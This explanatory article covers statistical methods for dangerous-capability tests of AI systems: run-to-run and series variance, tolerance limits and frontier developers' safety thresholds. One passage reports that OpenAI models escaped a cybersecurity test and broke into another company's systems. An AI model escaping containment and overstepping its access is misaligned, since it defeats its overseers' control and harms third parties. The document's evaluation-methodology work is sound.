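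For a test with many tasks, the average score is not enough to work out what share of the tasks a system will solve at least once in several attempts. Suppose the system in the invented example averages 41%. If it has a 41% chance on every task, it will solve about 93% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but if it always solves the same tasks and always fails the others, it will still solve only 41%.

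How much results vary between attempts and between questions depends on the kind of task. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models' results on the table questions varied less between attempts at the same question but more from one question to another. Extra attempts at each question would therefore probably help more on the logic set.

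A best-of-five score also assumes that somebody can recognise the best attempt. The tester can do this with an answer key. A hacker who gains control of a server knows that the attempt worked, but a novice with five different laboratory protocols may not know which is right. Counting the best of several attempts therefore seems more appropriate for hacking tasks than for written biology questions.

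McCaslin and colleagues expect that the mean and maximum will usually be the most informative scores to report. They include the maximum because a single dangerous answer can matter even when typical answers are harmless. A maximum tends to rise with the number of runs, so it means little unless the tester also reports how many there were.

### Which version, and how much help it gets

The rest of the invented claim concerns elicitation, which means the prompting, tools, training and computing budget the tester uses to bring out what the system can do. McCaslin and colleagues include a table of invented results for one model under different conditions. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work in steps.

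| Set-up | Mean score (95% confidence interval) | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% (42.1% to 52.5%) | 68.8% |
| More scaffolding | 52.6% (47.9% to 57.3%) | 71.2% |
| More scaffolding, higher resource limits, best of five answers | 63.7% (58.9% to 68.5%) | 81.9% |

With a limit of 60% on the mean, the model would pass under the two simpler set-ups and fail under the most generous one. A developer who picked the set-up after seeing the table could therefore choose whether the model passes.

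To make this choice on principle, the developer has to decide whose use of the system the test should imitate. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for recognising and handling dangerous capabilities, that user is a capable adversary. Testers are to use the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the testing should allow for attackers who train it further. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the capability people may later get out of the model.

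McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to specify whether they tested the version they will release, which safeguards were active, and what limits on time or output applied. If the developer tested only an earlier version, its report should estimate how much that version's capabilities differ from those of the release version.

### Why the limit has only one side

The claim S < L has no lower limit because only a high score counts against releasing an AI system, whereas an assay reading can be too high or too low.

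Statistical software often prints a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% of future results above the upper end. A tester who compares that upper end with L is therefore requiring a 97.5% probability that a future result falls below L. For the ten invented runs in STREAM, using the two-sided interval would raise the upper limit for the next run from about 63% to about 67%.

The interpretation of the result is also one-sided. In the STREAM illustration, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the skill, because the questions are multiple-choice and probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and further testing is needed. A model can do well on an easy test and still be of little use in a laboratory. L in the invented example is likewise a limit for ruling out a capability. If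 the system scores 55%, the developer cannot make its claim, but the score does not show that the system is dangerous. To show that, the developer would need harder tests with their own limit.

### Where a limit can come from

A laboratory can derive λ from how the result will be used, such as to check a medicine against its specification. Others have already worked out how much variation in strength is acceptable for patients. The AI developer has no such specification, so it needs an argument that connects a percentage on a test with the ability to cause harm.

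Human performance is one possible link between the claim and the limit. McCaslin and colleagues consider experts the most informative comparison for many chemical and biological tests, because people often regard expert-level performance as the threshold for high competence. Their 60% limit, however, is an invented score for novices with an undergraduate science degree. They reason that a model that does worse than novices on an easy test is unlikely to give expert advice in a real laboratory.

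Such a limit is uncertain because the human scores are. In another of the standard's illustrations, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. If a developer set L at the expert average, the limit could be wrong by about ten points in either direction, which may be more than the uncertainty in the model's score. A cautious developer could set L at the bottom of the interval or recruit more experts. The developer also needs to define "expert", and the people tested may have taken a shortened version of the test or answered only questions in their own field.

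Studies of how much a system helps people, such as the virus-protocol study cited by CSIS, are closer to the harm. But that study's result, 4.7 times the odds, does not give the number of extra successes. If 10% of people with only the internet could write a feasible protocol, about 34% could with the model. If only 1% could, the figure with the model would be about 4.5%. These percentages are not benchmark scores, so to derive L, a developer would have to run the benchmark on the models used in several such studies and look for the score at which the help becomes substantial.

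The answer would also depend on who receives the help. CSIS compares the resources an actor needs to a ladder, of which AI can supply some of the missing rungs. A well-equipped laboratory already has most of these resources and a novice has very few, so the same model can create very different risks in their hands, and one value of L cannot suit both.

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, recommends a third approach, which is to group tests by difficulty and plot the success rate at each level. The tester chooses a cut-off in advance, such as 10%, and reports the difficulty at which the success rate falls to it. With a 10% cut-off, if a system solved 90% of easy tasks, 40% of medium ones and 2% of hard ones, its capability level would be between medium and hard.

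Security specialists may find it easier to judge which tasks are worryingly difficult than what percentage of a mixed set is too high. But the 10% is still a choice, and Irregular leaves the question of which level is concerning to separate work on how attacks happen. That work may show that a single limit is inadequate, because an attack usually needs a combination of skills and several combinations may be enough. In Irregular's example, a model that can only write targeted phishing messages poses no threat of autonomous attacks on large corporate networks, but the risk changes dramatically if it also has basic knowledge of exploiting weaknesses and moving between machines.

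The invented example assumes that 50% is the right limit without any of this support. A real developer would have to justify the number.

### What the current rules contain

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the safety policies of 12 companies and finds capability thresholds in most of them. These thresholds do not have to include a test score, as the rules of three leading developers show.

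Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, describes its thresholds in words. One covers systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold for automated research is more numerical, since one way to meet it is for the rate of AI progress to double in a way that automated research may plausibly explain. But the policy's main text gives no score limit, number of repeats or confidence level for capability tests. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in great detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a system has passed a threshold. It calls instead for a strong argument that the risk is under control, and acknowledges that people may disagree about what makes a good risk assessment.

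Such arguments can get harder to make as systems improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI's framework comes closer to a decision limit. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", performance levels that OpenAI chose in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous capability. If the scores stay below them, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, may conclude that the model lacks the capability. It can also ask for more evidence, such as work with outside experts or laboratory studies. The final determination reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The framework's rules for measuring capabilities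 do not specify the threshold values, a number of repeats or a confidence level.

That text dates from April 2025, and OpenAI may have changed it since. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising it. In the July breach, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of another AI company.

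Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses "alert thresholds" to warn the company that a model may reach a critical level of capability before the next full assessment. The thresholds therefore include a safety buffer. They may be based on test results, expert assessments and other information. The framework's description of risk assessment gives no score limit, number of repeats or confidence level, and says that assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

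Google DeepMind may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges the risks acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This is reasonable for an early warning, since a threshold that triggers too early needs adjusting. But moving a decision limit would defeat its purpose, so it must not change once testing begins.

Dangerous-capability evaluations are also a key component of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to McCaslin and colleagues. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the code and a Californian law. The company says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so its case for meeting the European code depends in part on that framework's thresholds.

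NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, has sections on defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary, and cautions that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

### What a published result should include

A developer can publish its own limit even if no rule sets one, and STREAM recommends this. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and drew up 28 criteria. A report can earn full, half or no credit on each. To earn full credit for explaining what a test means, the developer must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, briefly justify them, and disclose whether it chose them before or after the test. Another criterion concerns the findings that would prove the developer's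 conclusions wrong.

For uncertainty, half credit requires a confidence interval with its confidence level, or another suitable measure such as a standard error. Full credit also requires the number of runs. The standard sets no minimum number of runs and no required confidence level. It covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can satisfy it if it gives readers enough information to see the flaws.

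A report can also earn full credit for uncertainty without giving an interval for the next run, though a reader can sometimes reconstruct one. In the invented report with ten runs, the confidence interval extends 5.2 points on either side of the mean. Dividing by 1.96 and multiplying by √10 gives a standard deviation between runs of about 8.4 points, close to the 8.2 in the illustration. This works only if the developer calculated the interval from the differences between runs. If it used the differences between questions, as in the shortcut that NIST discusses, the result doesn't measure variation between runs. A useful report therefore has to state how the developer calculated the interval, as well as its width.

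### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI's announcements about its model Astra show how such a decision can work in practice. A model reaches Critical, the most serious level in OpenAI's framework, for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. To set a decision limit, a tester would have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be.

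In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments. The announcement contains no scores or numerical limit, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison. OpenAI tightened its security because it could not show that the capability was absent, without waiting for proof that it was present. The invented claim puts the burden of proof in the same place, since the developer has to show that the score will stay below L.

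By 1 September OpenAI had run more evaluations, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that the evidence included public and private benchmarks and expert assessments, and that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for developing exploits. The exact position of a limit hardly matters when the score is perfect, so tolerance intervals would be more useful for a model whose scores were close to the limit.

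Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Crossing the threshold changed the conditions of release but did not prevent it. The developer in the invented example therefore also needs to state in its test plan what it will do if the runs do not support the claim. It might cancel the release, add safeguards or run more tests, and the right value of L may depend on which it plans to do.

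## Planning runs so that each source of variation shows

The developer in the invented example has written down a claim, a limit and what it will do if the runs do not support the claim. It has the budget for 12 runs of its 120 hacking tasks. Making all 12 in one afternoon would cost the least, but the test would probably look steadier than it is, because some things that affect the score hardly change in an afternoon.

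### What moves a score

| What can change | In the invented test |
|---|---|
| Random choices in the system's answers | New in every attempt |
| The tasks | The same 120 in every run |
| The prompt, scaffolding and tools | Fixed by the claim |
| The software and load on the servers running the model | May change from day to day |
| The grader | A checking program, which the developer sometimes updates |
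| Tool failures, such as a crashed target machine | Can spoil one attempt or a whole day's runs |
| The token budget (how much text the system may produce) | Fixed by the claim, but some attempts use it up |

Whether something on this list counts as noise depends on the claim. The invented claim specifies the tools, so a run with different tools would test another claim. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used results from 22 agent benchmarks to calculate how reliably each one ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffolding, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models, whatever the scaffolding. Even an unlimited number of extra tasks would have raised the figures for models by less than 0.1, because more tasks give no information about untried scaffolding. To average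 out a source of variation, a tester has to vary that source across runs.

### Tasks and answers

Every attempt in the invented test ends in success or failure. As before, let p be the system's chance of solving a given task, b the variance of p between tasks, and w the average of p(1 − p). If p̄ is the average of p, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = b + w.

The left side is the total variance in the result of one attempt at a randomly chosen task. Some of it, b, comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. The rest, w, comes from results that vary between attempts at the same task. A system that always solves the same 49 tasks has w = 0, while a system with a 41% chance on every task has b = 0.

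The total variation depends only on the average score, so at a given average, a system with steadier answers must have larger differences between tasks. This helps explain why NIST found opposite patterns of variation in its table and logic questions, despite their similar averages.

NIST separated the two components with generalized linear mixed models. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties are treated as draws from a bell curve whose width measures the variation between questions. NIST tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A developer who balances easy and hard tasks by human judgement may therefore end up with an unbalanced test.

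Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, studied more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when two models take the same test, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of problems does. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half that from random answers. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore make a comparison between two models much more precise.

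This may not hold when one system's score is compared with a fixed limit. The same tasks tend to be hard for two similar models, so most of the differences in difficulty cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The random variation in their answers doesn't cancel, and the difference contains the noise of both models. Subtracting a fixed limit of 50% cancels none of the differences in difficulty, so all of b remains. Wang also describes a simple statistical model of how p varies across questions. It fits the data well and implies that b and w are equal for a single system.

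Data from real agents suggest that the split varies. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three coding models on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model ten times with each combination of two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are), for 60,000 attempts in all. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

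One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% with one scaffold, so p̄(1 − p̄)/500 is about 4.5 squared points. Its standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, which is a variance of about 2.3 squared points, so answers account for about half of the 4.5. For Devstral-2 with the other scaffold, which averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, answers account for about a quarter.

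Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), did not remove the variation. In one case, two runs of the same model on the same task produced 93 identical tokens before diverging, one to "search" for some code and the other to "check" it. The first run ended with a broken program and the second solved the task. Wang found that on CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, lowering the temperature reduced the variance between answers to the same task but increased the variance between tasks, leaving the total about the same.

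A developer should keep the result of every attempt as well as the score of each run. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 coin-flip tasks, the estimate of answer noise from the five run scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual results. The estimate from individual results assumes that chance affects each task independently, which would be false if a tool failure lowered the score of a whole run. If the run scores vary much more than expected from the individual results, something is probably affecting many tasks at once.

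The individual results also show which items vary between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs of a coding agent on a test with 32 pass-or-fail items. The agent passed 15 items every time and failed one every time, so all the variation in passes came from the other 16.

### Prompts, scaffolding and graders

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, deliberately varied the testing conditions. They tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model tried each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed tool names and data formats, and introduced technical faults with a probability of 20%. Most models handled the faults and new formats well. Rewording caused more problems, although its effect varied considerably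 between models.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) is based on an earlier stage of this research, with 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. It recommends reporting how results vary on each task, which shows whether a system always fails the same tasks. This is also useful for dangerous capabilities, because if a system reliably solves the same 49 hacking tasks, specialists can examine those tasks and work out what an attacker could do with the system.

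Changing the scaffolding can have a large effect. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. The effect is sometimes smaller. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tried different scaffolds with open-weight models on a repaired version of the benchmark, and the choice affected cost more than accuracy.

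To measure such effects, a tester needs repeated runs with each scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks ranged from 40% to 67% across four scaffolds. But the noise in a single trial was about 13 points, so one trial per scaffold could not separate the scaffold's effect from the noise. *MedicalHarness* (2026) has a better design for this. It changes the scaffolding while keeping the tasks, model version, servers, time limit and set of random seeds the same, and it separates the scaffold's effect from the variation between repeated runs.

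Tests with written answers also need a grader, which is often another language model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge 141 answers to prompts from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements between judges about particular answers contributed another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5% by itself, though its effect varied between judges. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, about 80% of the variance came from differences between questions.

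Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the largest sources of variation before paying for repeats. On the safety benchmark, using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single judge and wording. A much larger design with eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%.

More questions cannot make up for having too few judges. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) collected 350,000 judgments from nine models and found that clearer grading can reduce the number of judges needed. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, a reliable ranking required 18 judges with generic instructions but only 3 with the benchmark's own instructions, scale and reference answers.

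However, Anand's reliability figures, like those of Hardy and colleagues, concern rankings. A judge who gives every system two points too many does not change the ranking, so the formulas leave out that error, but all of it counts when a score is compared with a fixed limit. These figures may therefore understate how much differences between graders or scaffolds matter for a release decision.

### Failures and limits on computing

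An agent can also fail because its computer runs out of memory. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, with six allowances of computing resources. Scores differed by six points between the largest and smallest allowances. Raising the allowance to three times the specified resources mainly reduced spurious failures. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks they could not solve before. The resource limit in the claim should therefore be high enough that crashes don't count as a lack of skill.

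Agents may also run out of tokens. Terminal-Bench reports fewer timeouts and errors in version 4.0 of its test, which has recalibrated time, processor and memory limits. Many of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the token limit. Rabanser and colleagues found that the amount of text and computing an agent used varied widely between attempts at the same task. A tight budget will therefore cut off some attempts by chance, and the developer should record which ones reached the limit.

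The test software can contain faults too. Dan and colleagues report that the program that checked solutions in the original SWE-Bench Pro sometimes started as many as 128 processes on small test files and crashed without running any tests. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Correcting them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents. A developer who repairs tasks halfway through the 12 runs will have scores from two different tests.

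Sometimes tasks do not run. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure issues. In a dangerous-capability test, counting a crashed attempt as a failure lowers the score and makes release more likely. It would be fairer to repeat any attempt that crashed for reasons unrelated to the AI system, and the developer should write this rule into the plan before seeing any scores.

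### From days and analysts to series

In an AI test, series correspond to the laboratory's days and analysts, and runs correspond to its repeated measurements, called replicates. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk on statistical models for such tests, also uses "replicates" for repeated passes through the questions.

The design is nested, which means that each run belongs to only one series. The score of run j in series i is

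score = μ + Sᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where μ is the long-run average, Sᵢ is the shift shared by every run in series i, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining variation of that run. If the shifts have variance σ_B² and the remaining variation has variance σ_W², repeatability is σ_W and intermediate precision is √(σ_B² + σ_W²). Statisticians call the shifts random effects. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that defence testers use them to account for daily changes in performance while drawing conclusions that extend beyond the few days of the test.

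Repeats within one series cannot show how much series differ, because they share the same Sᵢ, which cancels when one score is subtracted from another. A thousand runs in one afternoon would estimate σ_W very precisely but give no information about σ_B. They would also give a precise estimate of μ + S₁, which is easy to mistake for μ.

Even the choice of server can produce such a shift. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 simple questions about directions, 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The average scores were 83.3% and 84.0%. Random variation between runs would produce a difference at least this large only about 1.3% of the time. Another 90 runs through either service alone would not have revealed the difference.

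The developer in the invented example therefore makes three runs in each of four series. Each series takes place in a different week, after a fresh installation of the software and with the version of the checking program then in use. The model, tasks, tools and budget stay the same. The invented results are:

| Series | Tasks solved in each run (of 120) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48, 52, 51 | 41.9% |
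| 2 | 44, 43, 48 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 53, 57, 52 | 45.0% |
| 4 | 46, 50, 47 | 39.7% |

The overall average is 41%. The variance of scores within a series, pooled over the four series, is about 4.0 squared points, or a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

The four series averages have a variance of about 10.3. Some of this is only the luck of individual runs, because an average of three runs still has a third of their variance, or about 1.3. Subtracting it leaves

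σ_B² ≈ 10.3 − 1.3 = 9.0,

so the standard deviation between series is 3.0 points. The intermediate precision is √(4.0 + 9.0) = √13 ≈ 3.6 points. This is the relevant figure for a future run made on another day, although the upper limit must also allow for uncertainty in the estimates.

If the developer had made all 12 runs under the conditions of a single series, the average would probably have been close to 37.5% for series 2 or 45% for series 3. In both cases the runs would have had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, so the developer would have calculated a standard error of only 2.0/√12 ≈ 0.6 points for the average. With σ_B included, the standard error is √(9.0 + 4.0/12) ≈ 3.1 points for 12 runs in one series and √(9.0/4 + 4.0/12) ≈ 1.6 points for four series of three runs.

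Twelve series of one run each would reduce it further, to about 1.0. But the developer could not separate the two kinds of variation from the run scores alone, and would have to prepare 12 set-ups. Four series are a compromise, but give only a rough estimate of σ_B. If the shifts follow a bell curve, an approximate 95% confidence interval for σ_B is 1.4 to 12 points. Adding runs to the existing series would hardly narrow this interval, so a developer with money for more runs should usually spend it on more series.

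The developer also needs to check that the runs and series are real repeats. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges initially returned stored copies of earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. In *Accelerate Bench*, the three rounds of scores come from the attempts that finished first, second and third on each task. They can be used to measure variation between runs, but they do not come from three separate set-ups. Attempts that share conditions can also succeed or fail together, which matters especially when successes are rare.

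Day, software and grader all change together in the invented plan, so the 3.0 points cannot be traced to any one of them. Finding the cause would require a crossed design, which pairs every version of one factor with every version of another. This is easy for graders, since the developer can save the system's answers and have each grader mark all of them, but each software build would need new runs.

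### What the same 120 tasks cannot show

All 12 runs used the same tasks, so they say nothing directly about how the score would change with another 120. The formula for the total variance gives an indirect estimate, provided that the tasks are a random sample of some larger population. With an average score of 41%, the total is

0.41 × 0.59 / 120 ≈ 0.00202,

or 20.2 squared points. This is called the Bernoulli variance, after the name for a result that can only be success or failure. The variance within series, 4.0, estimates the part due to answers. The remaining 16.2 is due to the choice of tasks and gives a standard deviation of about 4.0 points. The variance between series, 9.0, is separate, because a shift shared by all the tasks does not average out over them.

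About 80% of the 20.2 therefore comes from differences between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends using this share, called the intraclass correlation, to measure how consistent agents are. The invented system is fairly consistent. Its answer variance is the same as if it had a 50% chance of solving each of 23 of the 120 tasks and always solved or always failed each of the others.

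Choosing other tasks would thus add slightly more variation (4.0 points) than repeating these tasks on another day (3.6 points). The invented claim covers only these 120 tasks, so the 4.0 points don't affect it. A developer who wants a wider claim could draw a second set of 120 tasks in the same way and run the system on both sets in each series. The difference between the two sets' long-run scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.0 × √2 ≈ 5.7 points. If the system averaged 46% on the second set, the five-point gap would be well within the range expected from the choice of tasks.

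## Computing the limit for future runs

The 12 invented runs average 41%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points within a series and 3.0 points between series. The developer needs to know how high the next run might score in a new series with its own shift. The simple tolerance formula from the laboratory example cannot answer this because it treats all results as independent.

### Mee's formula

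Mee (1984), in *β-Expectation and β-Content Tolerance Limits for Balanced One-Way ANOVA Random Model*, dealt with results that come in series of equal size. Suppose there are p series of n runs each. Let s_IP be the intermediate precision, and let R be the variance between series divided by the variance within them. The upper β-expectation limit is

average + t · s_IP · √( 1 + (nR + 1) / (pn(R + 1)) ).

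As in the simple formula, the 1 stands for the scatter of the next run and the fraction for the uncertainty in the average. In the invented data, R is 9.0/4.0 = 2.25, so the fraction is

(3 × 2.25 + 1) / (12 × 3.25) = 7.75/39 ≈ 0.199.

If the runs were independent, the fraction would be 1 divided by the number of runs. The effective sample size of the 12 runs is therefore 1/0.199, or about 5, meaning that they determine the average only about as well as five independent runs would.

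The multiplier t is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution. Its degrees of freedom, which express how much information the data contain about the spread, are approximately

ν = (R + 1)² / [ (R + 1/n)² / (p − 1) + (1 − 1/n) / (pn) ].

The first term in the square brackets comes from the series averages and the second from the differences between runs in the same series. For the invented data, the terms are 2.22 and 0.06, which gives ν = 10.56/2.28 ≈ 4.6. Twelve independent runs would have given ν = 11. Most of the information about the spread comes from the four series averages, so a larger n can raise ν only a little.

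With 4.6 degrees of freedom, t is 2.05, so the limit is

41 + 2.05 × 3.61 × 1.095 ≈ 49.1%.

This is below the decision limit of 50%, so the runs narrowly support the developer's claim. If the average had been 42%, the system would have failed.

Ignoring the series would have made the result look safer. The simple formula, which treats the 12 scores as independent, gives a limit of 47.3%. If all 12 runs had been done under the conditions of series 2, which averaged 37.5%, the limit would have been about 41%.

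The verdict also depends on ν, which is an approximation. A sum of two variance estimates does not follow the distribution that Student's t requires, so Mee used Satterthwaite's method, which finds the closest distribution of the right type. *Inference in the balanced one-way random effect ANOVA* (2015), a tutorial with computer code, applies the same method to the whole prediction error, including the error in the average. This lowers ν to 4.3 and raises the limit in the invented example to about 49.3%.

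Software can make a bigger difference. Francq, Lin and Hoyer (2019), in *Confidence, prediction, and tolerance in linear mixed models*, noticed that the statistics program JMP calculated prediction intervals with the degrees of freedom for the average. Four series give only 3 degrees of freedom, which raises t to 2.35 and the limit to 50.3%, so the same 12 scores would fail.

Francq and colleagues tested both choices on simulated data, with 10,000 data sets for each design. Intervals with JMP's degrees of freedom were too wide. Intervals based on Satterthwaite's method had coverage close to the stated 95%, except when there were few series and most of the variation lay between them. With five or more series, their coverage was above 93%. The invented test has four series and about 70% of its variation lies between them, so its true limit may be slightly higher than 49.1%, and the margin of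 0.9 points is too small to rule out a failure.

### What would lower the limit

The table shows how the upper limit depends on the claim and on the plan for the runs. Every row uses the same average and the same two variances, although new data would change them.

| Claim and data | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|
| Long-run average, four series of three runs | 44.8% |
| Next run, four series of three runs | 49.1% |
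| Next run, four series with unlimited runs in each | 48.5% |
| Next run, 12 series of one run | 47.7% |
| Next run, unlimited series | 46.9% |
| Next run on a fresh set of 120 tasks, four series of three runs | about 53% |

The limit for the long-run average is a one-sided confidence limit. Treating the four series averages as independent results gives a standard error of 1.61 points with 3 degrees of freedom, so the limit is 41 + 2.35 × 1.61 ≈ 44.8%. A developer that had made its claim about the long-run average would have passed comfortably.

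If the same 12 runs are spread over 12 series, one per series, the runs are independent and Mee's formula reduces to the simple one, with an effective sample size of 12 and ν = 11. This lowers the limit by 1.4 points, whereas unlimited extra runs in the existing four series would lower it by only 0.6 points.

*One-Sided Tolerance Limits in Balanced and Unbalanced One-Way Random Models* (Krishnamoorthy and Mathew, 2004) includes a simulation showing that the number of series can matter more than the total number of results. The simulation calculated upper limits meant to exceed at least 90% of future results with 95% confidence. The true 90th percentile was 1.28 standard deviations above the average. When half the variance lay between series, four series of 100 results each typically gave a limit 2.92 standard deviations above the average. Seven series of two results each typically gave a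 limit of 2.37, closer to the true percentile, with 14 results instead of 400.

No amount of data can bring the limit in the invented example below 46.9%. Even if the developer knew the average and the spread exactly, the limit would be 41 + 1.645 × 3.61, the score that one run in twenty exceeds. To lower it further, the developer would have to make the test less variable, for instance by using the same version of the checking program throughout.

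The last row gives the limit for a wider claim that covers a new set of tasks of the same kind. If the current and new sets are random samples from the same population, each adds a variance of about 16.2 squared points. This raises the variance of the prediction error from 15.6 to 48.0, a standard deviation of 6.9 points, and the limit rises to about 53%. The developer's 12 runs therefore support a claim about the current tasks but not about a new set.

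### Right on average

A β-expectation limit keeps its promise only on average over many validation studies, and the developer carries out just one.

Suppose exactly 95% of a system's runs score below L, and the developer makes 12 independent runs. The calculated limit will fall below L, and the system will pass, a little over a third of the time. The next table compares this rule with a stricter one, which uses a β-content limit with both the share and the confidence set at 95%. The figures assume 12 series of one run each and scores that follow a bell curve.

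| Share of the system's runs that score below L | Chance of passing with the β-expectation limit | Chance of passing with the β-content limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% | 5% |
| 99.4% | 91% | 40% |

The bottom row describes the invented system if its true average and spread equal the estimates.

With more runs, a system at exactly 95% becomes more likely to pass the β-expectation rule. Its chance is about 45% at 100 independent runs and approaches 50% as runs are added, because the calculated limit approaches the true 95th percentile, which for this system equals L, and is about equally likely to land on either side. But a system at 90% would almost never pass with 100 runs, so nearly all the wrong passes would go to systems very close to the requirement. With a dozen runs, a system at 90% passes about one time in eight.

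### Adding a confidence level

When the data come in series, a β-content limit has to exceed the 95th percentile, μ + 1.645 × √(σ_B² + σ_W²), and the developer has to allow for uncertainty in the mean and both variances at once. No simple exact formula exists, because the calculation depends on the unknown ratio of the two variances.

Mee treats the data as if they were an ordinary sample with the effective size and degrees of freedom calculated above. The multiplier then comes from the noncentral t distribution, a skewed form of Student's t that gives exact one-sided limits for ordinary samples. For the invented data, the multiplier is about 3.9, so the limit is 41 + 3.9 × 3.61, or about 55%. This exceeds 50%, so the system fails.

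Krishnamoorthy and Mathew avoid the pretence by using simulation. The computer repeats the following steps thousands of times:

1. Draw a random value for each of the two variances, from the range that the data make plausible.
2. Draw a random value for the long-run average, allowing more error when the drawn variances are large.
3. Calculate the 95th percentile of the scores that these values imply.

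The limit is the value that 95% of the calculated percentiles fall below. A shortcut formula also gives the limit without simulation. Both methods give about 58% for the invented data.

In Krishnamoorthy and Mathew's tests, the simulated limit had an actual confidence of 94% to 99% when the stated confidence was 95%. The shortcut worked well when at least half the variance lay between series, as it appears to in the invented test. When there were many series and they did not differ at all, the shortcut's actual confidence fell to 76% in one design and 65% in another. The simulation is therefore safer for a developer who does not know how much the series differ.

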